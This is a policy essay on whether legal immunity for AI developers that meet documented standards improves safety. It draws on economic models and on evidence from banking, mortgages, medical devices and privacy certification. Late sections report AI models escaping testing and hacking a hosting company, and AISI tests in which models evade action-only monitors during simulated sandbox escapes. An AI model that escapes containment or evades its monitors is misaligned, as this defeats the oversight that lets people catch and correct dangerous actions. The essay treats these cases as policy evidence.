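The same liability exemption can make a firm more dangerous if it would otherwise pay for the harm it causes, but safer if it would avoid paying for most of that harm anyway. Critics of these exemptions usually have the first kind of firm in mind, while supporters more often have the second.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI developer has a 10 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that costs $100 million. The expected harm is $10 million a year, and the developer can reduce it in two ways. Documented controls, such as written risk assessments and access logs, cost $1 million a year and cut the chance of an accident by 2 percentage points. Safety work that outsiders find hard to check, such as having experienced engineers look for unexpected failures, costs $3 million a year and cuts the chance by 5 points.

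A developer that bears all the harm does both. It spends $4 million and still has a 3 per cent chance of an accident, so its total expected cost is $7 million, the lowest of any choice for both the developer and society.

Now suppose a legislature gives immunity to any developer with the documented controls. The developer keeps the controls, because they earn the immunity, but drops the unchecked work, which would cost $3 million and save it nothing. Its own cost falls to $1 million. The chance of an accident rises to 8 per cent, and the total cost to society of precautions and expected harm rises to $9 million. Victims, who could previously recover their losses, now bear all $8 million of the expected harm.

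The result is different if the developer expects to pay for only a fifth of the harm, perhaps because most victims could not trace the harm to the developer. If it does nothing, it expects to pay $2 million a year in damages. The documented controls would reduce that by $400,000, and the unchecked work would reduce it by $1 million. Each costs more than it would save the developer, so the developer does neither, and the cost to society is $10 million. If documented controls bring immunity, the developer can spend $1 million on them and avoid the full $2 million in damages. It adopts the controls, and the cost to society falls to $9 million.

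Victims as a group gain nothing from that improvement, because they bear $8 million either way. Without the exemption, that is four-fifths of $10 million, and with it, all of $8 million. The exemption leads to fewer accidents, but no victim is compensated, and the developer keeps the whole $1 million gain.

A legislature might respond by requiring both kinds of work, which would cost a developer $4 million. The developer that bears a fifth of the harm would not do the work, because immunity saves it at most $2 million. Only developers that expect to bear more than 40 per cent of the harm would meet the stricter condition. The table shows what a developer does in each case and the yearly cost to society.

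| Share of harm the developer bears without an exemption | No exemption | Immunity for documented controls | Immunity for both kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Neither: $10m | Neither: $10m | Neither: $10m |
| 10–40% | Neither: $10m | Documented controls: $9m | Neither: $10m |
| 40–50% | Neither: $10m | Documented controls: $9m | Both: $7m |
| 50–60% | Documented controls: $9m | Documented controls: $9m | Both: $7m |
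| Over 60% | Both: $7m | Documented controls: $9m | Both: $7m |

In the table, the stricter condition never makes the outcome worse, and between 40 and 60 per cent it leads to safety work that liability alone would not. But this assumes that a verifier can confirm the $3 million of work, which outsiders find hard to check.

### When unchecked work continues

The 60 per cent threshold comes from a simple rule. Let *s* be the share of the harm that the developer still bears after any exemption, *d* the reduction in the chance of an accident, *H* the cost of the accident and *c* the cost of the work. The developer continues work that nobody checks only if

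*s* × *d* × *H* > *c*

Here, *s* × 0.05 × $100 million must exceed $3 million, so *s* must be above 60 per cent.

Full immunity reduces *s* to zero, but weaker protection leaves some of it in place. Suppose a rebuttable presumption defeats three in ten of the claims that would otherwise succeed. A developer that used to bear all the harm would now bear 70 per cent, and would still have a reason to do the unchecked work. The developer that bore a fifth would now bear 14 per cent. Adopting the documented controls to get the presumption would cut its expected damages from $2 million to $1.12 million. That saving is less than the controls cost, so it would not adopt them. The presumption therefore does little where liability is weak, though it preserves good incentives where liability is strong.

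A firm's incentive to take a precaution depends on its share of liability for the harm that precaution prevents. Ball's proposal in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* would lift tort liability only for users' misuse. Suppose misuse accounts for 30 per cent of the harm a certified developer causes. The developer would still be liable for the other 70 per cent, but for none of the harm that monitoring its customers would prevent. It would have a reason to cut the monitoring unless its governance body checked the monitoring or a court would call the cut grossly negligent. Under Ball's variant with a $500 million limit, the developer would still be exempt from liability for a user's $100 million fraud, because the fraud falls below the limit.

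### Which firms want protection most

Immunity is worth more to a riskier firm than to a careful one. Suppose two developers have the documented controls and would otherwise bear all the harm they cause. One has an 8 per cent annual chance of a $100 million accident, and the other has an 18 per cent chance. Immunity is worth $8 million a year to the first and $18 million to the second. If a certificate cost $10 million a year and did not reduce risk further, only the riskier developer would buy it.

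This is adverse selection, which researchers have also reported among websites that bought the TRUSTe privacy seal. Charging more for certification makes it worse, because the careful firms drop out first. The problem is smaller if the riskier firm has few assets. A start-up with an 18 per cent chance of an accident might be able to pay only a fifth of the damage. Immunity would then be worth $3.6 million to it, less than to the careful developer.

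A good audit can reverse the pattern. If the careful developer always passes and the riskier one passes 40 per cent of the time, the riskier one's expected gain from applying falls to $7.2 million. A fee of $7.5 million would then deter the riskier developer but not the careful one. With these figures, the careful developer has the stronger reason to apply only if the audit fails the riskier one more than 56 per cent of the time.

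Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026) work out in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* when a regulator can get unsafe AI providers to stay out of the market by choice. In their model, a provider pays a fee to enter the market and receives a licence whose value depends on its test results. The regulator sets the terms so that a provider that breaks the rules can't expect to recover its fee, while one that complies can expect a profit. They prove that such terms exist only if any random mixture of failing systems also fails.

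Many checklists do not meet that requirement. Suppose a chatbot must correctly handle at least 80 per cent of medical questions and 80 per cent of conversations with suicidal users. A company has one model that scores 100 per cent on medical questions and 70 per cent on conversations with suicidal users, and another with the opposite scores. Each model fails one test, but if the company sends each user to one of the two at random, it scores 85 per cent on both tests and passes without improving either model. A regulator could set terms that exclude such mixtures, but Singh and colleagues show that those terms would also exclude some providers that comply. Their result assumes that providers know how their own systems will perform and care only about expected profit.

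### Rewarding only what can be measured

In the worked example, the developer drops the unchecked safety work because immunity has made it unprofitable, not because it competes with the checked work. In practice, the same engineers may do both, in which case rewarding the checked work can draw them away from the unchecked work even if the firm remains liable.

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, studied this problem using the example of teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. The teachers may shift effort from encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to teaching the basic skills that the tests measure. In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The employer should reward the measured task only if the benefit of a little more effort on it is greater than the benefit of the unmeasured effort it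 displaces. The reward should be smaller if the measurements are unreliable and the worker dislikes risk.

Suppose an hour of documentation prevents $200 of harm, and an hour spent looking for unexpected failures prevents $500. If each extra hour of documentation takes half an hour away from the search, the firm prevents $200 of harm but allows $250 that the search would have prevented. Rewarding documentation would then do more harm than good, even though documentation is useful. If each extra hour of documentation takes only six minutes from the search, the firm allows only $50 of harm to prevent $200, and the reward is worthwhile.

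The effect reverses if the tasks help each other. A good incident log might show engineers where to look, so rewarding firms for keeping one could also improve the search. The case against rewarding documentation therefore depends on how safety teams work, which we can't determine from the theory.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. An AI company could have a compliance team keep the records while other engineers look for failures. That would protect the engineers' time but not their budget, because a firm with full immunity would owe no damages for the failures they missed.

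### Lighter inspection as a reward

Some workplace and environmental agencies reward firms with fewer inspections, and can inspect more often again if a firm misbehaves. In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington used this kind of threat to explain why firms often comply with American environmental law despite weak enforcement. According to *Regulatory Dealing*, firms comply much of the time even though the Environmental Protection Agency rarely pursues the violations it sees and the expected penalty is small compared with the cost of compliance.

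Harrington answered that a regulator can sort firms into two groups. A firm caught breaking the rules moves to a group with frequent inspections and higher fines, and can return to the lightly inspected group only after passing an inspection. Cason and Gangadharan (2006), in *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, tested the model on 114 students playing the part of firms. In the lightly inspected group, a student faced a 20 per cent chance of inspection each round and a fine of 50 experimental dollars. In the stricter group, the chance was 50 per cent and the fine was 300. In one version of the game, compliance cost 200 per round, and a student who passed an inspection in the stricter group had a 90 per cent chance of leaving it.

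The expected fine in the stricter group was only 150 per round, so a firm that ignored the future would never comply. But each round had a 90 per cent chance of leading to another. By the model's formulas, a firm in the stricter group that always broke the rules would expect to lose 1,500 in total. If it complied until it left the group and then broke the rules again, it would expect to lose about 877. The prospect of lighter inspection makes compliance worthwhile when the fine alone does not. If the chance of leaving were only 10 per cent, a firm that complied would expect to lose about 1,737, so it would stop trying.

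In the model, a firm with these costs breaks the rules whenever it is in the lightly inspected group and complies only in the stricter group, where it would spend about 31 per cent of its time over a long period. Firms with very low compliance costs always comply, so the lightly inspected group contains both firms that comply and firms that don't. A firm's place in that group therefore gives regulators only weak evidence that it is safe.

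The students behaved roughly as predicted, though less consistently. They complied 63 per cent of the time in the stricter group and 11 per cent in the other, compared with the model's predictions of 100 per cent and zero. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that Harrington's results may not hold when firms' costs differ and the regulator doesn't know them, as would almost certainly be the case with AI developers. *Regulatory Dealing* offers a different explanation for the puzzle, in which the agency tolerates some violations in exchange for better compliance elsewhere.

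### Clear standards and vague ones

*Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) shows that the legal uncertainty that worries Ball can make a firm either too careful or too careless. A firm that might escape liability has less reason to take care. But extra care also makes a court less likely to hold the firm liable, and a firm that isn't held liable pays no damages, even for harm that would have happened anyway.

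Suppose the developer in the worked example already has the documented controls and is deciding whether to do the unchecked work, which would prevent $5 million of harm. It pays damages only if a court finds it negligent. If it expects a 90 per cent chance of losing in court without the work and a 10 per cent chance with it, the work cuts its expected damages from $7.2 million to $0.3 million. It would therefore pay up to $6.9 million for the work, more than the harm prevented. If courts are so unpredictable that the chances are 50 and 45 per cent, the work cuts expected damages from $4 million to $1.35 million, a saving of $2.65 million. If the work costs $3 million, the developer skips it, even though it would prevent more harm than it costs.

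These errors don't cancel out, even if courts are as likely to be too strict as too lenient. Calfee and Craswell show that firms are most likely to do too little when the right level of care would bring the risk close to zero. This could apply to some severe AI risks, if good precautions can nearly eliminate them.

A clear safe harbour removes both distortions, but it also removes the legal reason to exceed the standard, as the California committee warned. Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation Through Legal Uncertainty*, argue that some vagueness is useful because it preserves that reason. Firms with very different costs tend to take the same level of precaution when a standard is clear, whereas a vague standard gives those that can take precautions cheaply a reason to do more. These firms may also assume that precautions are cheap for everyone and that a court will therefore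 expect more. A large AI developer with its own testing staff might take extra precautions under ordinary negligence law but do only the minimum under a safe harbour.

Firms seem to value clarity for its own sake. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, observe that large, well-advised companies will accept less favourable rules if the rules are clear. A legislature might therefore persuade some developers to accept a demanding standard without offering them immunity, by stating exactly what the standard requires.

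### What the example leaves out

A firm can lose business after an accident even if nobody sues. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a developer that supplies an AI system to competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbot might give customers bad legal advice. The agencies lose business when the chatbot goes wrong, so they spend on safety. Competition generally leads them to spend more than would maximise the industry's profits. The developer may spend too little, because the agencies don't pay it the full value of its safety work.

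A developer with full legal immunity might therefore continue the safety work that the standard doesn't check if an accident would cost it enough in lost sales. This is plausible when the victims are its customers, but less so when a driverless car hits a pedestrian. Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risks.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that markets give firms stronger reasons to prevent small accidents and faulty products than to prevent catastrophes that hurt outsiders. Even a fully liable developer might take too little care because it expects a government rescue, has overconfident founders or is racing for market share. Insurance can make the developer less careful by paying for its mistakes, or more careful if the insurer inspects it and charges more for dangerous conduct. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks insurers could reduce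 catastrophic risk, but probably only under a carefully designed mandate.

The example also has only one firm, whereas several companies often contribute to an AI product's safety. In the two-company model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), a weak minimum standard can leave a product less safe than no standard would, though some stronger rules leave both companies better off. Tsoy finds no such backfire and attributes the earlier result to that model's simplified costs and lack of competition and bargaining. Minimum standards are not exemptions, but the disagreement shows how much these predictions depend on a model's assumptions about the industry.

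Finally, the developer in the example knows the size of each risk and the effect of each precaution, but real developers and the legislators who write the conditions often don't.

### Four disputed facts

Much of the disagreement over exemptions comes down to four questions that evidence could help to answer.

1. Does the standard track risk? The documented controls cut the chance of an accident by 2 points. If they cut it by nothing, immunity would persuade the developer that bears a fifth of the harm to waste $1 million on paperwork, and the cost to society would rise from $10 million to $11 million.

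2. Is the verifier reliable? The example assumes that only firms with the controls get immunity. A careless or compromised verifier would also protect firms without them, and would lose the power to keep riskier firms from applying.

3. What happens when inspectors step back? Firms may work to keep their privileges, or cheat because they are unlikely to be caught. Harrington's model allows for both.

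4. How much deterrence is lost? Immunity for documented controls does the most damage when firms would otherwise bear more than 60 per cent of the harm, as they might after a car crash with an obvious cause. If they would bear only a fifth, as might happen in a fraud that victims can't trace to a particular model, liability was not producing any safety work for the exemption to remove.

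## Does meeting the standard reduce harm?

A standard may measure risk well until firms are rewarded for meeting it. The best evidence comes from banking, where researchers could compare the same measurement with and without a reward attached. Mortgage lenders, medical device makers and employers have worked under similar conditions and have much longer track records than any AI company.

### Banks that measured their own risk

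Regulators require a bank to fund part of its lending with its shareholders' money, called capital, so that shareholders absorb losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Banks prefer to hold less capital because it is expensive. In 2007 an international agreement called Basel II gave them a way to do so. A bank could keep roughly the old rules, under which most corporate loans needed the same capital however risky the borrower was. It could instead use its own models to estimate each borrower's chance of defaulting within a year, and hold less capital against safer loans.

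The condition was demanding. A bank had to build a costly risk management system and show supervisors that it had used each model internally for at least three years. Supervisors approved a model only once it satisfied them, and the bank then had to check it against actual defaults every year. *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2021) covers 1,603 German banks. Only 45 of them applied, but they accounted for about half of the loans.

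Supervisors approved the models one loan portfolio at a time, which created a natural experiment. A machinery maker, for example, might have borrowed from two of the 45 banks, and both had to estimate the chance that it would default within a year. The first bank's estimate already determined how much capital the loan needed, while the second bank's portfolio was still waiting for approval, so its estimate didn't affect capital. Behn and colleagues compared such estimates for the same company in the same year. They were 22 to 29 per cent lower where they determined capital, which implied capital requirements 12.5 to 17.5 per cent lower.

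The lower estimates were also wrong. In an earlier version of the study, Behn and colleagues reported that the estimates banks used for regulation fell short of actual default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points, a large error when the median estimate was 0.38 per cent. If the formula had used actual default rates, the banks would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76 per cent more.

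The banks seem to have known that their risk estimates were too low. On average, they charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they understated, and interest rates predicted defaults better than the estimates did. Banks that were short of capital understated risk more, as did banks for which lending was a larger part of the business. The understatement was also worse under a version of the rules that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves.

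Behn and colleagues don't think this was fraud. A bank's estimate of a borrower's default risk did not fall significantly when an existing loan moved to the new rules. The errors were concentrated in new lending. For loans made in the year after the reform, banks' estimates understated defaults in 2010 by about one percentage point more than for loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have a reason to aim at it. A bank might have lent more to companies whose weaknesses its model happened to miss.

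The reform may also have had benefits, since the banks that used models expanded their lending by about 9 per cent relative to the others. Behn and colleagues did not try to weigh the extra lending against the weaker protection from losses.

This result is discouraging for laws that let AI developers assess their own models. The banks had years of data, an agreed definition of default and supervisors who examined each model, and their estimates were still too low. A developer estimating the chance that its model will help somebody make a weapon has almost no past cases to check the estimate against. More encouragingly, the understatement was smaller for the very few companies that also had an outside credit rating, perhaps because supervisors could compare the two numbers.

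### The 43 per cent rule

American mortgage law is closer in form to the AI proposals because it protects lenders from their customers' claims. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress required lenders to check that borrowers could repay. If a lender doesn't check, the borrower can use that as a defence against foreclosure, as Credit Slips' *Usury Laws Are Dead. Long Live the New Usury Law* (2013) explains. But the law presumes that a lender has complied if the loan is a "qualified mortgage".

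From 2014, the definition capped the borrower's monthly debt payments at 43 per cent of monthly income, according to the Dallas Fed, part of the US central bank. The regulator waived this cap for loans that the government-backed companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could buy, so the cap mainly affected loans too large for them.

DeFusco, Johnson and Mondragon (2020), in *Regulating Household Leverage*, used the jump in legal exposure at 43 per cent to measure how lenders responded. Interest rates on the affected loans rose by only 0.10 to 0.15 percentage points, but the rule eliminated 15 per cent of the affected market and reduced borrowing for 20 per cent of the remaining borrowers.

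Lenders changed their conduct to get the protection, but DeFusco and colleagues estimated that the same reduction in debt would have lowered default rates only slightly during the housing crisis. Rice Business' *How a rule to protect consumers reduced access to credit*, a summary from Johnson's university, attributes this to the choice of measure, since the ratio of debt payments to income is only weakly linked to default. A surgeon with large savings can manage a ratio of 45 per cent, while somebody with no savings and an insecure job may not manage 35. The equivalent in the worked example would be immunity for documented controls that barely reduced the chance of an accident.

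The cap was only one part of the standard. The Center for Responsible Lending's *Underwriting Standards for Qualified Residential Mortgages*, a comment from an advocacy group, supported the proposed criteria because they would restrict loans whose features were associated with higher default rates, such as undocumented income or payments so low that the debt grew. *Why the Ability to Repay Rule Is Vital to Financial Stability* (2020) defends the wider duty to check what borrowers can afford. The default estimate doesn't refute either position, because it concerns only the cap, at a time when lenders had already abandoned many of the worst loans.

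In December 2020 the regulator decided to replace the cap with a limit on how far a loan's interest rate could exceed the market average. The German evidence gives some support to this change, since interest rates there predicted defaults better than the banks' official estimates did. An interest rate is also expensive to fake, because a lender that cuts it to qualify gives up income.

### As safe as the last one

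Most medical devices that need the FDA's permission before sale get it through a process called 510(k) clearance. The manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate, but usually doesn't have to run a clinical trial. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, and the chain can go back to products sold before Congress introduced the system in 1976. The FDA's change plans for AI devices, by contrast, set a test for each new version.

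*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the ancestry of DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip through 95 devices and more than five decades. Each device in such a chain can closely resemble the one before it, even if the last has little in common with the first. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

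Recall counts alone don't show whether the FDA's full review makes medical devices safer than clearance does. Zuckerman, Brown and Nissen (2011), in *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process*, examined 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 in which the fault could cause serious harm or death. Cleared devices accounted for 80 of them and fully reviewed devices for 21, but the FDA clears far more devices than it fully reviews. If it had cleared 20 devices for every one it fully reviewed, the recall rate would have been about five times higher for fully reviewed devices. That higher rate would not show that full review makes devices worse, because the FDA reserves it mostly for the riskiest products.

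Kadakia and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem in *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* by comparing cleared devices with each other. Devices whose predicates had undergone the most serious class of recall were more than six times as likely as the others to undergo one themselves. A new device can pass a test of equivalence by closely copying a dangerous one.

Clearance protects manufacturers from lawsuits less than full approval does, so its main reward is quicker entry to the market. The Illinois, Maryland and Vermont bills would give AI developers a larger reward, protection from product liability suits, based on a similar comparison with their competitors.

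### Policies that courts take at face value

A condition can lose its meaning even if nobody misstates a number. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, described how this happened with employment discrimination. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating but didn't say in detail how to comply. Employers responded with written policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices. Lawyers and personnel managers recommended these to one another until people expected a law-abiding employer to have them.

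In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), Edelman and colleagues analysed 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly accepted the existence of a policy or procedure as evidence that a company treated its staff fairly, without examining whether it worked. Edelman called these policies and procedures symbolic structures. Some do change how a company treats its staff, but from the outside they look much like those that don't.

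In Edelman's account this took decades, and judges could have stopped making the inference at any point. A statute that presumes due care whenever a firm has a risk management policy would require judges to make the same inference from the day it took effect.

Ari Waldman, a law professor, applied the theory to privacy in *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) and *Industry Unbound* (2021). Waldman interviewed lawyers, privacy staff and engineers. The companies Waldman described had privacy officers, training courses and impact assessments, but their engineers still designed products with little thought for privacy. An assessment might be a form that somebody filled in after the important decisions had been made.

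Bamberger and Mulligan reached a more favourable view in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), especially of American and German companies where senior privacy officers had real authority. Their view may differ from Waldman's partly because they relied mainly on interviews with leading privacy officers, who would naturally see their own influence, while Waldman also talked to the engineers whom those officers were supposed to influence. Neither set of interviews can establish how common each kind of company is.

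### What the NIST framework and ISO 42001 require

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023, groups 72 desired results into four parts, called govern, map, measure and manage.

A company that follows NIST's framework assigns responsibility for AI risks and trains the relevant staff. It describes what each system is for and whom it could affect, chooses how to measure the risks, and tests the system before release and regularly afterwards. It then decides whether to go ahead, which risks to deal with first and how to shut the system down if necessary. NIST does not certify anyone, and it lets each organisation decide how much risk to accept.

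The fleet company in the pedestrian case could therefore have followed the framework and recorded a decision that the risk was tolerable. Sending the cars out might still have been careless, but the framework gives no accident rate for deciding whether it was.

ISO 42001, published in December 2023, is stricter about procedure. An organisation must have an AI policy approved by its top management, and must assess risks and how its systems could affect people and society. It must also carry out internal audits, review the results and correct any failings. An annex lists 38 controls, on subjects such as data quality and incident reporting, and the organisation can leave some out if it justifies doing so. Unlike NIST's framework, ISO 42001 is designed for certification by outside auditors. But the certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't mean that any particular system has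 passed a safety test.

No published study appears to show that organisations that adopt either standard have fewer AI failures than similar organisations that don't. NIST wrote in the framework that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future. Fryc calls the two standards "road-tested guides" for building trustworthy systems, but cites no test of whether they work.

A good study would be difficult because careful companies, which would have fewer failures anyway, may be more likely to adopt a standard. Companies that keep good records may also appear to have more failures, because they notice more of them. Researchers could avoid some of these problems by following companies that seek certification at different times and comparing their incidents before and after, much as Behn and colleagues used the staggered approval of bank models. They would need incident reports that companies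 file whether or not they are certified, but most AI companies have no duty to file any.

Single incidents can't show how much meeting a standard reduces harm. California's 2025 transparency act, SB 53, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. In 2026, OpenAI's models nevertheless escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI then asked the state to toughen the law, which the company had once opposed. The hack shows that a published framework doesn't prevent every serious failure, but it doesn't show how many failures such frameworks do prevent.

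### Measures that go out of date

Measures of AI risk can stop tracking it even if no company tries to exploit them. California law, Illinois law and the FRONTIER Act all treat 10^26 training operations as a sign of danger, and a developer that stays below that line avoids the duties they impose, however capable its models are.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvements in training methods.

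Days earlier, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, had argued that a lower threshold of 10^25 would burden small developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports that he put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations. Kaplan's data show that this figure is far too high for most recent Claude models, though Sacks's point about cost is still valid.

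In a LessWrong reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Anthropic's very largest models may still have exceeded the threshold. One such model is enough to bring a company under Illinois's audit law if its revenue is also high enough. The gap is more serious for a developer that has never trained a model that large. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take about 10^25 in two years, and a newcomer could build it while staying well below the threshold.

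OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed pretraining loss as a different measure for limits that developers would adopt together. It measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, so a lower figure indicates a stronger model. Unlike computing power, it reflects better methods. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model learns by trial and error. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

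Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss alone could lead developers to do more reinforcement learning, which may carry its own safety risks. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this effect, in which effort moves from what the rule measures to what it doesn't. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out that developers could also manipulate the measure. For example, a very capable model that never used the letter Z could score badly at predicting ordinary text. They still consider a limit on loss harder to game than a promise to write a viable safety case, because the limit involves a concrete number.

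Safeguards can lose their value in the same way. Many developers use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and written reasoning for signs of trouble. In pre-release tests, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. When testers told recent models to escape weak simulated sandboxes, the models more often evaded a monitor that had access only to their actions, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind that summary, that some of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening faster than they had expected.

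An exemption might require a developer to monitor its models' reasoning. If the monitor catches 90 per cent of dangerous actions when the law passes but only 60 per cent two models later, the share it misses has quadrupled, from 10 to 40 per cent. The developer would still be exempt because it still has a monitor and records. A condition that set a minimum detection rate and required a new test for each model would guard against this better, provided the test stayed realistic.

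### The case for records and habits

Supporters of process standards can reply that procedures change what people do, even when nobody can measure the result in advance. Perhaps the closest evidence for ISO 42001 comes from workplace safety. OHSAS 18001, a standard for managing health and safety at work, required policies, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections, as ISO 42001 does, but set no maximum injury rate. *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?* (Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel) studied American workplaces and found that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by about 20 per cent, with no sign that the drop came from worse record-keeping. The workplaces that sought certification also tended to be safer to begin with, the opposite of adverse selection.

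Some procedures work better than others. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), in *Best Practices or Best Guesses?*, followed 708 American workplaces over three decades to see which diversity programmes led to more women and Black people in management. Training for managers did little. Employers got the broadest improvement by making particular people responsible for progress, such as a committee or a full-time member of staff. This complicates Edelman's account, because it means some of the structures she studied were more than symbols. It also suggests that a legislature should care more about who has authority over a release than about how many employees have taken a course.

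Surgical checklists show that a procedure's effect can depend on the way people adopt it. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent of patients after eight hospitals introduced a short checklist for operations. Ontario later pressed all its hospitals to use surgical checklists and report how often they did. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared death rates at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted the checklists. The hospitals reported using them in nearly every operation, but deaths fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Neither study had a control group, so the contrast isn't conclusive. Compliance reports also wouldn't distinguish a surgical team that stops to discuss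 the patient from one that ticks the boxes afterwards.

None of the certified workplaces or the eight hospitals gained immunity from lawsuits by following the procedure. The German banks did benefit, and their estimates were worse where the benefit depended on those estimates. The favourable evidence therefore supports process standards more than it supports rewarding firms for meeting them. Workplaces can also count their injuries and learn from them within a year or two, which AI developers cannot do with rare disasters.

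The bank example does support one part of the reply, that required records can expose a weak standard. Germany's central bank expanded its reporting rules in response to Basel II, and from 2008 banks had to report their default estimates and losses on each large loan. Without those records, Behn and colleagues could not have discovered that the banks were understating risk. An AI developer's incident log could be used in the same way, if regulators, researchers or injured people can get access to it.

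## Can the verifier be trusted?

A developer that wants a certificate pays its verifier and can usually choose which one to hire, so the verifier has a reason to keep the developer happy. In the 2000s, organisations that sold privacy seals to websites worked on the same terms, and a researcher found a way to check their work.

### Privacy seals

Websites paid an organisation called TRUSTe for a seal showing that it had approved their privacy practices. Benjamin Edelman found in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it.

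Edelman took a large internet provider's list of more than 500,000 popular websites. He looked up their ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service whose robots checked each site's downloads for spyware and gave the site a fresh email address to see whether spam arrived. According to Edelman's summary, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, 5.4 per cent of the sites TRUSTe had certified were untrustworthy by this measure, compared with 2.5 per cent of the other sites.

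Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe objected that SiteAdvisor was no authority on privacy and sometimes wrongly rated sites as untrustworthy. But such mistakes would raise the figure for both groups. They could explain the gap only if SiteAdvisor was harsher on the kinds of site that buy seals, such as shops with sign-up forms. Edelman still found a significant gap when he compared only complex commercial sites. A better objection is that the seal concerned privacy policies, not spam, so a site could follow its policy and still flood its users with email.

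A rival seal, BBBOnline, did much better. Datamation's *How Trustworthy Is the TRUSTe Logo* reports that SiteAdvisor gave a bad rating to 3 of the 284 sites that displayed the seal, or 1.1 per cent. If those sites had been no better than uncertified ones, about seven would have had bad ratings, and the chance of seeing three or fewer would have been about 7 per cent. There is therefore strong evidence that BBBOnline's sites were better than TRUSTe's, but weaker evidence that they were better than sites with no seal.

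Edelman (2006) pointed out that a certifier is unlikely to set tough rules when it earns money for each seal it issues and nothing for rejecting an applicant. BBBOnline also charged its applicants, between $225 and $5,000 a year, but it had a better record, which Edelman attributed to a detailed evaluation that included a requirement to join a local Better Business Bureau. A certifier can evidently charge its clients and still be strict, though it may lose some of them to a more lenient rival.

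TRUSTe had told the public that it reviewed every certified company each year. In November 2014 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that TRUSTe had skipped this review more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle the case, less than $200 for each review it allegedly skipped.

### Safe harbours for children's privacy

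TRUSTe also ran a programme that gave companies special legal protection, which its ordinary seal did not. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 restricts what companies may collect from children under 13 without a parent's consent. It lets the FTC approve private programmes with rules at least as protective as its own. A company that follows an approved programme's rules counts as complying with the FTC's rules. The company chooses and pays the programme, so this arrangement is one of the closest existing parallels to the AI schemes in which private verifiers compete for clients.

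The programmes' record is poor. *"Won't Somebody Think of the Children?"* (Reyes et al., 2018) reports automated tests of 5,855 popular free Android apps for children, which found potential violations of the law in most of them. Potential violations were also common among the few apps that an approved programme had certified. An automated test can't settle whether an app broke the law, but it can detect an app sending a child's data to advertisers, and the programmes could have run similar tests. In 2017 TRUSTe paid $100,000 to settle claims by New York's attorney general that it had not checked children's websites properly for tracking by other companies.

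The FTC approved the first programme in 2001 and did not remove one until August 2021. Its staff had warned Aristotle International that it might not be monitoring its member companies adequately, and Aristotle withdrew. The FTC could have revoked its approval of any programme during that time, but it had little information about how well each one was checking its members.

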